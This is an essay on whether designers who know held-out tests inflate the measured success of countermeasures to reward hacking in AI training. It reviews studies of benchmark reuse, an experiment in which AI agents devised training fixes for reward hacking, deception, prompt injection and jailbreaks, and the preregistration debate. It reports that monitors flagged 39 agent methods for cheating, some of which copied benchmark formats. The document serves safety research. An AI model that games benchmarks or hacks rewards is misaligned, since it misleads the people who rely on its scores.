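If designers know the held-out exploits, their choice of ideas is no longer independent of the test, even if they never train on it. More of the ideas that don't work in general may then pass. The table changes only the pass rate of these bad ideas and keeps MacDermott's other numbers. The higher pass rates are invented.

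| Bad ideas that pass | Chance that a passing idea works | Average number of ideas tried to get a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 45% | 18% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1 |

If 45% of bad ideas pass the test, passing raises the chance that an idea works from 10% to only about 18%. If 90% of them pass, good and bad ideas pass equally often and the test is worthless. The team would also need fewer attempts to get a method through the test, and could mistake this for progress.

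MacDermott acknowledged that real teams use earlier scores to decide what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random. This can cause overfitting, though in practice far less than training on the test does. MacDermott also accepted that when few ideas work, most of those that pass a weak test still don't. If 1% of ideas work and those are twice as likely to pass as the rest, an idea that passes has about a 2% chance of working.

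In a published reply, another writer objected that the comparison leaves out half of the calculation. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a passing idea works = (pass rate of good ideas / pass rate of bad ideas) × odds that an idea works before testing.

Training on a test usually makes the first factor worse, but it may improve the second. If the improvement outweighs the loss, the team is more likely to get a good model. The reply concluded that neither policy is always better. It added that a developer may be able to afford only a few training runs, and that the best use of a good test may be to learn which ideas to abandon.

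This matters for designers who know the held-out exploits, because studying exploits may give them better ideas. In the example where 45% of bad ideas pass, the share of ideas that work would have to rise from 10% to about 33% for an idea that passes to again have a 50% chance of working.

Another objection in the reply is that the ideas may not be independent. They come from the same community and often from the same people, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. A team that gets its first pass after nine failures should therefore be less confident than the 50% figure suggests. Shared knowledge of the test has a similar effect, because it can help all of a team's bad ideas pass for the same reason.

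### Evidence that test reuse did little harm

The best reason to think the bias is small comes from benchmarks that researchers have used for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10.

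The newest models generally lost less accuracy than older ones. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older type of method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If a decade of tuning to the old tests had caused these drops, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. The order of the models hardly changed on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they used only the images that human labellers had most often matched to the category, accuracy on ImageNet was about 2 points higher than on the original test. They couldn't rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

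Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It usually divides each test set at random, shows competitors their scores on the public part, and uses the private part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. It found little or no overfitting, even with up to 35,000 submissions, and the effect among the best submissions was typically under one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

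Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. They repeatedly chose among 30 random configurations of settings such as the learning rate, using either separate validation data or the test data itself. Tuning on the test data inflated scores, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs. On the two image benchmarks, both methods picked the same configuration in over 40% of runs, so tuning on the test data gained nothing in those runs.

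These results are strong evidence that not every reused test is worthless, but they are much weaker evidence about a test with a few exploit families, mainly because such a test is so small. If a method carried 100 bits of information about a test with 50,000 independent items, that information could inflate its score by at most 2.6 points on average. If the test had 13 families instead, knowing that the method carried only 100 bits would not limit the possible inflation.

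The exceptions in the Kaggle study also involved small tests. One competition had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, much as 400 prompts may come from only four exploit families. Another had a public test set of 90 items. Roelofs and colleagues did not count these as examples of overfitting, because small tests are noisy and the gap narrowed among the best submissions. But they suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting on small samples even under the Ladder, a scheme that updates a competitor's public score only after a large enough improvement.

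The competitors also got only scores as feedback. They didn't see the correct answers and weren't supposed to know which items were in the public part, so they had less guidance on what to change than a designer who knows which exploits are in the test.

One common explanation for the good results is that researchers respond only to clear improvements over the best previous score, which limits how much they learn from a test. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection can weaken when a benchmark reports several scores, as a test with separate hacking rates for each exploit family would. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing between two models, then combining the rules that the feedback favoured. The 90th-percentile gap between the reused test and fresh data, averaged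 across the benchmarks, was 4.1 points when the feedback was a single overall score and 8.4 points when it also revealed trade-offs between tasks. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem, and a team that never runs its held-out test can't carry out such an attack. Still, their result is a reason not to extend the Kaggle findings to tests with many separate scores.

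Rankings may stay reliable even when the scores are biased. Models kept nearly the same order in the ImageNet study, and Fregonara and colleagues also found little change in order when every model was tuned on the test. But they warn that comparing a model tuned on the test with one tuned on separate data favours the first. The example of the twenty exploit families had this problem, and the informed designer usually outscored a better method.

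## What happened when researchers knew some tests but not others

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies measured what happens when researchers can see their scores. The closest evidence about designers who know which tests are coming is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which reports an experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including reward hacking. Most of the designers were AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They knew which benchmarks would score their training methods but never saw the test items, and a further benchmark was kept from them altogether. Separately, 28 human researchers proposed methods for the same named benchmarks without receiving any scores.

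The named benchmarks resemble held-out exploits that a team knows about but doesn't train on, and the withheld benchmark resembles exploits the team doesn't know about. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because the agents received scores on the named benchmarks after every attempt.

### What the agents knew

Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five named benchmarks. The agents' briefing explained what each one measured, how it was scored and how well the untrained model did on it, with a one-line hint about how to improve. For a benchmark that tested for invented facts, the hint was to answer using only what the passage states. The briefing also said that another, unnamed benchmark would test whether the method generalized. Chen and colleagues named the scored benchmarks deliberately, because in ordinary alignment research "human researchers know which benchmarks they are trying to improve".

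Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, chose a method, and wrote it up as a short paper, which Chen and colleagues froze before the result came in. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden data, such as benchmark items or answers written by a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received its scores, and started again. Across the ten problems, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

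Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark as the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scores zero, so the agents had a strong reason to look for methods that worked on all the named benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following.

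### The reward-hacking benchmarks

For reward hacking, the agents trained Qwen3.5-2B. Two of the named tests, revealed reward and world-affecting reward, came from the earlier study of hacking in GPT-3.5 Turbo and included multiple-choice and free-form questions. Another, by Denison and colleagues, tested whether a model would tamper with the rubric for grading its work. The withheld benchmark used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-adventure games, to test whether the model would choose reward over ethical conduct.

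The best of 44 methods closed 96% of the gap on the named benchmarks, the highest figure for any of the ten problems. It also lowered accuracy on grade-school arithmetic by 10 points. The capability check did not flag this because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

These benchmarks differ from the coding exploits in djinn. Adventure games are a very different setting from questions about reward, but Chen and colleagues required every withheld benchmark to involve the same underlying mechanism as the named ones. For example, they consider lying under pressure and lying on instruction to be different mechanisms, so they wouldn't use one to test a fix for the other. Their withheld benchmarks are therefore more like new examples of a known exploit family than like a new family.

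### Gains on all ten withheld benchmarks

For all ten problems, the method that ranked first on the named benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the withheld one.

| Problem | Gap closed on named benchmarks | What was new in the withheld benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text-adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model is processing) | 79% | A model using tools |
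| Jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) | 67% | A different family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, from a benchmark already in use |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from a benchmark already in use |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
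| Sycophancy | 26% | A new dataset with repeated pushback |

If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, all ten would succeed about once in a thousand tries. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view of design knowledge, that methods designed with knowledge of certain tests help only on those tests. The agents had the names of the tests, hints about them and often more than 150 rounds of scores, yet their methods still helped on a benchmark they had not been told about.

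But beating an untrained model shows only that some of the gain carried over. A method that closes 96% of the gap on known tests could still do much worse on tests its designers had never considered.

The agents may also have known more about the withheld benchmarks than the design suggests. These benchmarks all came from published work, and the literature survey covered the main datasets and benchmarks for each problem. An agent working on jailbreaks could have correctly guessed that the extra test was StrongREJECT. There is no evidence that any agent designed a method around such a guess, but a ban on using benchmark data wouldn't have prevented it. The people running the experiment knew the withheld benchmarks and wrote the definitions of misbehaviour that the agents worked from.

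### One named benchmark instead of several

To find out whether the variety of named benchmarks caused the generalization, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, and then tested the team's best method on the others.

| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (named and scored) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
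| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the two Tensor Trust results that the method was specific to the benchmark the agents had worked on. The last row comes from a chart in the same report, which also shows a gain of 69.4% on InjecAgent, the withheld benchmark for prompt injection in the main experiment. If they had relied on InjecAgent alone here, the method would have appeared to generalize almost perfectly, even though it failed on two other withheld benchmarks. Perhaps InjecAgent and Open Prompt Injection reward similar behaviour, since both hide an instruction in material that the model has to process.

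Chen and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Each of three eight-agent teams worked on a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total, of which 453 were trained and scored. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. They then tested each team's winner on the three other scores in the set. For every team, one score rose and two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

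That average can be misleading because one of the three scores is the share of harmless requests the model answers. A model that became more cautious could do better on jailbreaks and worse on harmless requests, and the two changes would partly cancel out. But two of the three scores fell, so every winner must have got worse on at least one of the other jailbreak benchmarks.

Agents in an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had also found methods that depended on the data used to develop them. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. The researchers then applied two ideas that had worked on chat data to mathematics and coding. One worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where it relied on a skill the strong model mostly lacked. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering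 tasks, agents' scores during development could also be much higher than their scores on unseen cases.

The agents in all these experiments received scores while they worked, so the results can't show how much of the narrowness came from knowing the test and how much came from the scores. They do suggest that a designer with several varied tests in mind is less likely to produce a narrow method than one with a single test in mind.

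### What the designers did with the names

The write-ups show that hiding a benchmark's items didn't stop agents from trying to use what they knew about it, most obviously by imitating it. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and ten of these involved training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of the ten reached the top three for its problem, but so few cases are only weak evidence that copying a format doesn't help much.

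The winning method for deception used knowledge of the named benchmarks more subtly. Those benchmarks were three parts of MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. To motivate its method, the agent described how a small model fails on "the MASK family of honesty probes". For example, a model may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but go along with a passage that gives the capital as Sydney. The agent then built training examples in three forms: questions asked under pressure, passages to complete, and false statements to correct.

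According to the write-up, the method copies no question, phrasing or form of answer from any benchmark. That can be true even if MASK influenced the design. Gelman and Loken's question is whether the agent would have included passages to complete if MASK hadn't had a section on continuing text. The agent might have thought of them anyway, and it had also received scores by then, so the write-up alone isn't enough to answer this.

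The best human proposal for deception is more informative, because its author had no scores at all. The known benchmarks and scoring rule appear in the reasons for all three of the choices discussed earlier:

- **Loss.** The researcher avoided training on pairs of better and worse answers. One reason was that published attempts had sometimes backfired. Another was that, with a geometric mean, getting worse on any one benchmark would reduce the total to zero.
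- **Data mixture.** The training prompts covered three ways of abandoning a belief. The researcher described the behaviour they were meant to teach as the shared cause "behind all three benchmarks".
- **Stopping rule.** The researcher proposed keeping the checkpoint that did best on its weakest kind of prompt, which suits a score that depends heavily on the weakest benchmark.

None of this is cheating, since the task was to do well on those benchmarks. Knowing the benchmarks also didn't clearly make the method narrower. The researcher knew there would be a hidden benchmark too, and chose to train for consistency partly because it seemed likely to carry over. But the proposal shows that knowing about a test can influence the loss, the data and the choice of checkpoint before anyone runs the test.

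### Thirty ideas without feedback

All 28 human researchers had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, averaging two and a half. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and a list of the named benchmarks, and could use AI assistants to search for papers and help with writing. Chen and colleagues implemented each of the 30 ideas, trained three copies of the model with different random seeds, and scored them. The researchers couldn't revise anything, so *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the report with a more cautious title, calls their methods "one-shot".

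| Problem | Human ideas | Gap closed by the best human ideas | Hours until the agents did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51% and 68% (two ideas) | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 7.4 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 14.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2%, or 15% for an idea that failed the capability check | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 0%, or 23% ignoring the capability check | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 6.7 |
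| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 0.0 |

Only deception ideas came close to the agents' results, and most of those did badly. Anthropic reports an average of 20% for all six, about what two such successes and four failures would produce. None of the five reward hacking ideas both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

If knowing the benchmarks' names and general content were enough to produce high scores, these researchers should have done much better. The agents began with similar knowledge, but on six of the seven problems they needed hours of trial and error to overtake the best human idea. On social bias, they took 6.7 hours to do so, even though they only had to score above zero. Most of the improvement in this experiment seems to have come from feedback and repeated attempts.

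The low scores also limit how much the human methods could have been overestimated. A method that closes 10% of the gap on known tests and does no harm on unknown ones can't have been overestimated by more than 10 percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring about leakage through the researcher, but less so for the two successful deception ideas, whose higher scores left more room for overestimation.

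The human results are not a good estimate of how much design knowledge can do. Scores were combined with a geometric mean, so an idea that helped on two benchmarks but not on a third would score zero. The researchers also had no chance to adjust their settings. The best deception proposal described its learning rate and other values as starting points to tune, but nobody tuned them. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time, resources and incentive to develop stronger ideas.

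The most important difference is that the 28 researchers had no feedback at all, while a team building a countermeasure normally gets plenty from its training exploits. Such a team can fix a broken penalty or a bad learning rate without running the held-out test, and can use its knowledge of that test to choose among the working versions. The researchers' results show that knowing a test helps little by itself, but it might help more in a team that can already get its methods to work.

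Better methods can't fully explain the agents' higher scores either. The winner was usually the best of about 150 scored attempts, so chance will have inflated its score somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

### The final test

The top method for each problem beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose the best of the leading methods for two more tests, one on larger models and one using Petri. Petri is an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with the model being tested, and a judge model scores the result. Because the withheld benchmark had helped select the method, Chen and colleagues call it a validation set and treat only the Petri audit as the test.

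The effect of this selection was probably small. For the seven problems that the human researchers worked on, Chen and colleagues chose among the top three methods, which carries at most 1.6 bits of information. On a benchmark with 200 independent items, about the average size here, the bound from the previous section limits the resulting optimism to about 5 percentage points on average.

The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in the Petri audit on almost every problem and conversation length. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For two problems, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods.

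| Method's rank on the named benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement on the audit came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. Further gains on the named benchmarks made little difference to the audit, which would be expected if the later methods were increasingly fitted to those benchmarks. But small models may instead have reached the limit of how safely they could behave, or the gains may have continued too slowly to detect with four methods per problem. Chen and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

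Another result shows more clearly that known tests can rank methods wrongly. In a separate run on sycophancy, the agents could train only methods that a judge model considered surprising. The best one closed 34% of the gap on the named benchmarks, compared with 23% in the ordinary run. In the Petri audit, however, it did worse than the ordinary run's best method and only slightly better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the same restriction left the benchmark score at 41%, but the audit result was much better. There was only one run of each kind, so chance could explain some of this, but neither audit result could have been predicted from the named benchmarks.

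Petri also partly depends on the named benchmarks. Its instructions are to create new scenarios that elicit the behaviour those benchmarks measure, so it tests unfamiliar situations rather than unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Later in the study, agents used Petri scores to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, closing 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agents had selected their method using Petri, it could no longer serve as a final test in that experiment.

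### The missing comparison

Every group in the study knew the named benchmarks. To measure the effect of that knowledge, Chen and colleagues would have needed another group that worked on the same problems without knowing the benchmarks. Comparing scores on named and withheld benchmarks isn't a substitute, because one benchmark may be harder than another.

With a second group, the difference in difficulty would cancel out. Let *K* be the benchmarks that only the informed group knows, *W* the benchmarks that neither group knows, and *S* the average share of the gap closed. The effect of knowing *K* is then

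[*S*<sub>informed</sub>(*K*) − *S*<sub>informed</sub>(*W*)] − [*S*<sub>uninformed</sub>(*K*) − *S*<sub>uninformed</sub>(*W*)].

Neither group should receive scores on *K* during development, or the result would include the effect of that feedback. Both could still get feedback from separate training tasks, as a real team would.

A short search of the literature found no experiment that compares informed and uninformed designers of safety training in this way. Ai and colleagues came closest with their signal-filtering task, where only some agents could read the evaluator's code, but all the agents received scores and none was training a model. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) had agents design ways to evaluate AI models, then compared the frozen designs with six benchmarks used in development and eight sealed ones. It found that a close match to one benchmark did not make a design useful more broadly.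 But it had no group of designers who worked without the six known benchmarks.

AI agents would make the missing experiment much cheaper. Chen and colleagues have released their code, and put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. But it would be harder to make sure that the uninformed agents were really uninformed, since they may remember public benchmarks from their training. Cutting off web access might not help much. In *OWE-Bench*, agents told to look up earlier work scored no better with web access than without it, and often named the relevant method before searching.

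Results from agents might not apply to people either. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that agents' mistakes may be unlike human ones, and that agents with the same weights and training may make mistakes that are more alike than a group of people's. If so, an experiment with hundreds of copies of one agent would measure that agent's bias precisely but give a much less certain estimate of human researchers' bias.

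## What preregistration fixes and what its critics say

Psychologists' best-known remedy for forking paths is preregistration, in which researchers write down their hypotheses, methods and analyses before seeing the data. They post this plan to an independent registry, which dates it and keeps the original. On the form at AsPredicted, a preregistration site, researchers state whether any data exist yet, what their main hypothesis is, how they will measure the outcome, which analyses they will run, which observations they will exclude and how many they will collect. Readers can later compare the paper with the plan. Researchers may depart from the plan, but they should say where and why.

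For a registered report, researchers submit their plan to a journal before collecting any data, and the journal decides on that basis whether to publish. If it accepts, it promises to print the results however they turn out, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. This prevents reviewers from rejecting a study because its result is dull, which they can still do with an ordinary preregistration. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and over 300 journals have since adopted it.

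### Predictions and postdictions

*The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) made the standard case for preregistration. It distinguishes predictions, which researchers make before they know the outcome, from postdictions, which explain an outcome they already know. Science needs both, but data that suggested an explanation can't also test it, and hindsight makes it easy to mistake a postdiction for a prediction. For example, a biomedical researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, finds an improvement on one of five measures, and decides that this was the relevant measure all along. A dated plan would show which measure the researcher had named. It would also restore the usual meaning of the p-value, because the choice of analysis could no longer depend on the data.

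Nosek and colleagues expect some plans to change. In one of their hypothetical examples, a researcher plans to test 100 infants but can recruit only 60, and some of them fall asleep. She should report the changes, and readers will still know more than if she had never written a plan. Researchers can also register a decision tree for what they will do depending on how the data turn out. They could register a bad one, such as trying different exclusion rules until p falls below 0.05, but then anyone could see it. Registering every study doesn't help if a laboratory gets one positive result in 20 attempts and reports only that one.

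Nosek and colleagues' discussion of existing data comes closest to the case of a team that knows its held-out exploits. In their example, a political scientist registers an analysis of religiosity and volunteering, using a survey in which she has never looked at either variable. But she already knows that political ideology and charitable giving are related in the same survey. Ideology is probably related to religiosity, and giving to volunteering, so she has a fair idea of what she will find. Nosek and colleagues call this partial blinding. They advise her to register the plan anyway and to state what she knew when she wrote it.

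A team could register its finished countermeasure in the same way, run the held-out test once and report the result. This would prevent the team from changing the method in response to the result and make a failure harder to hide. But if knowledge of the held-out exploits had influenced the choice of penalty before registration, the team could follow its plan exactly and still get an inflated score. Stating what the team knew would warn readers about this leakage through the researcher, but it would not make the score less inflated.

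### Weak theories and capable readers

Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that preregistration neither makes statistical tests more informative nor helps researchers develop better theories. If someone's random guess about an experiment happened to come true, nobody would trust their next prediction more, even if they had registered the guess beforehand. In the authors' view, what a test can show depends on how well the statistical model matches the theory, and in psychology the match is usually poor.

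The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles. Wagenmakers listed ten points of agreement, including that preregistration can't make up for a weak theory, but said its purpose is instead to stop researchers from unwittingly biasing a test toward the answer they want. Astrophysicists have much stronger theories than psychologists, and they still hide data from the people analysing it. Wagenmakers challenged the critics to name one theory in psychology strong enough to leave only one possible analysis.

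This is a good answer on bias, but the critics' point about theory still matters for reward hacking. To expect success on unknown exploits, a team needs some account of what the training changed in the model and why that change should apply to other flaws, and registering a prediction doesn't provide that account.

Registering a prediction also differs from registering an analysis plan, as *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* points out in reply to Nosek and colleagues. Beall and Tracy's study of red and pink shirts shows why registering only a prediction isn't enough.

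Rubin argues instead that readers can often judge a test without knowing what the researcher originally planned. If a researcher planned test A but ran test B, readers should ask whether B is a good test. Rubin calls information about the original plan historical transparency. Contemporary transparency, which Rubin considers more useful, means giving clear reasons for the analysis, sharing the data and checking the alternatives. Suppose a researcher claims that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, but reports only the test of green ones. If the data file contains 20 colours, readers can see the problem without a plan. Rubin acknowledges that the researcher could delete the data for the other 19.

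*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* also argues that valid statistical inference doesn't require preregistration. In a debate hosted by the Psychonomic Society (*#PSprereg*, 2019), Klaus Oberauer asked why a registered analysis should have special status when it is as arbitrary as any other. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, recommend running all reasonable analyses and reporting how the conclusion varies, whether or not the researchers registered one of them.

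Rubin's approach works best when alternatives are quick to try. A reader with a psychologist's data file can apply a different exclusion rule in minutes, but testing a different penalty means training another model. Open files are also unlikely to include penalties the team never thought of because it had other exploits in mind. But Rubin is right that a plan isn't the only way to make a result believable. If a countermeasure works on exploits its designers could not have known about, it hardly matters what they planned beforehand.

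### Vague plans and quiet changes

Preregistration can help readers only if researchers write specific plans and report their departures from them. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the 23 articles that earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. These articles had 38 plans. Claesen's team set aside 11, four because they couldn't tell which document was the final plan and seven because the plan lacked something basic, such as a sample size or a statistical analysis.

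Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans and one disclosed every change. The other 24 contained at least one change that the article didn't fully disclose. Such changes were most common in the statistical analysis (13 studies) and in the rules for excluding data (12 studies). When Claesen and colleagues asked the original researchers for comments, some said reviewers had suggested the changes. Others had left out steps they considered too routine to mention, such as removing duplicate responses from the same IP address.

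Claesen and colleagues don't treat these changes as evidence that anyone manipulated the results. Some were probably trivial, since they counted any clear discrepancy, even a slightly larger sample than planned. But they also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, so a team could appear to follow its plan perfectly because the plan left the details open.

Newer research has found similar problems. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024) found that only 28% of the papers it checked had followed their plans or disclosed every change. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026), on sports science, found that more than two-thirds of preregistered articles reported hypotheses that were not in the plan. It also cites an analysis of 459 registered psychology studies, which found that 52% left out a registered hypothesis and 57% added a new one.

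A public plan makes changes detectable only if someone compares the manuscript with it, and reviewers seldom catch them. According to the same paper, a study of 201 preregistered articles in the PLOS journals found that only 18% of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration in their reports, and 10% discussed how the manuscript compared with it.

### Fewer positive results, and truer ones

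In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

This gap could have several causes. Journals may have been rejecting null results, or researchers may have been leaving them unpublished. Researchers may also have been using flexible analyses to get positive results, which registered reports prevent. Or they may choose the registered format for riskier hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues think less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the gap. But we can't tell from the percentages alone how much more likely the positive findings are to be true, as an invented example shows.

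Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies, 460 of which look for an effect that exists. If they detect a real effect 90% of the time and mistakenly find one 5% of the time when none exists, they get 414 true positives and 27 false ones. In the last row of the table, they also use all the flexibility that Simmons and colleagues simulated, which raises the false-positive rate to 60.7%.

| | Positive results in print | Null results in print | Share positive | Positive results that are true |
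|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed analyses, everything published | 441 | 559 | 44% | 94% |
| Fixed analyses, few null results published | 441 | 18 | 96% | 94% |
| Flexible analyses, few null results published | 742 | 31 | 96% | 56% |

Moving from the middle row to the top row adds 541 published null results, which are valuable to anyone trying to find out what doesn't work, but it doesn't make a positive result more likely to be true. Moving from the bottom row to the top row changes the published percentages in exactly the same way and also makes positive results much more trustworthy.

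*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) argues that, for a finding with a given p-value, the expected chance of replication (a repeat of the study getting the same result) depends on the distribution of true effects and not on publication bias. It also finds that, despite stronger signs of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result is significant), observational studies replicate better than randomized trials because their samples are larger. Preregistration does not by itself increase a study's sample size.

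For ordinary preregistration, even the evidence about what gets published is mixed. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 psychology studies that had won a preregistration prize or badge with 193 related studies that weren't preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. Schäfer and Schwarz had earlier found positive results in 64% of preregistered publications and 79% of others, but the 64% figure included registered reports.

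Preregistration may work better when it is more detailed. Absolutely Maybe, a blog hosted by PLOS, describes an analysis by Abel Brodeur and colleagues of randomized trials in economics. Preregistered trials showed as much sign of p-hacking as those that weren't preregistered, but trials with a full analysis plan seemed to show less. A possible explanation is that many registrations are too vague to constrain researchers.

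Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, offers an unusual test of preregistration because most scientists think there is nothing to find. One of its journals introduced a forerunner of the registered report in the 1970s. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite research showing that these reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles. If psychic powers don't exist, every significant result in either group was a false positive, so the early registered reports misled readers less often. The comparison doesn't show whether the researchers produced fewer false positives or just published more of their failures.

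Almost all of this evidence compares researchers who chose to preregister with researchers who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Nosek and colleagues conceded that there was not yet enough experimental evidence that preregistration makes findings more reproducible. Only five of the 105 studies in *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a 2025 review of many kinds of reform, were randomized experiments. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) covered 355 researchers, 299 of whom had used preregistration. They generally believed that it improved their projects, though it also meant more work. This is a reason to expect researchers to use preregistration, but not strong evidence that it makes their results more likely to be true.

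### The debate in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers took up preregistration later. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of language-technology papers and found four that mentioned preregistration. They proposed questions for researchers to answer before different kinds of study. Before an experiment, researchers would state their hypotheses, parameter settings and data, including how they would split the data for training and testing. Before an error analysis, which examines a system's mistakes, they would state which errors they expect to find. People always have such expectations, and writing them down lets readers see how they might have influenced the search.

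They also argued for registered reports, partly because reviewers could catch a design flaw before anyone ran an expensive experiment. Gelman and Loken had admitted that preregistration "hardly seems possible" for most of their own applied projects, because they learned so much from looking at the data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues thought this was true of language research too. They suggested that researchers explore existing data and then preregister a follow-up, such as a test on newly collected examples.

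Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, answered with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart points out that the surest safeguard is to register before the data exist, but few NLP papers introduce new data. When a paper uses existing data, the researchers may already have explored the dataset or read about it. Zeny replies that it would be good if preregistration encouraged people to build new tests. The published exploit catalogues raise the same problem, since a team could have studied the test before registering a plan that uses them.

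Socart also worries that people who publicly predict success will defend the prediction more stubbornly. And failures are harder to establish than successes, because one good result shows that a technique can help, while showing that it never helps would require testing every version. If a registered countermeasure failed, readers could reject that version but would learn less about the general idea.

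As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for studies that test a hypothesis in an area where a false positive could do serious harm, such as medical or legal decisions. Researchers could label other work as exploratory. They argue that mistakes in most language research do little harm because other groups quickly correct them. By that reasoning, a claim that a countermeasure works on unknown exploits is a good candidate for preregistration if a developer will rely on the claim when deciding whether to release a model.

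Conferences have experimented with preregistration, for example in workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2020 and 2021. But *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI venues still didn't require it and argues that they should.

### A plan in two stages

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) presents a preregistration plan that lets researchers keep developing their models after they register. Before training, they register the question, the outcome they will predict, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare against. They can then try as many models as they like on the training and validation data. After choosing a model, they register its details and any changes to the original plan, and only then run the final test.

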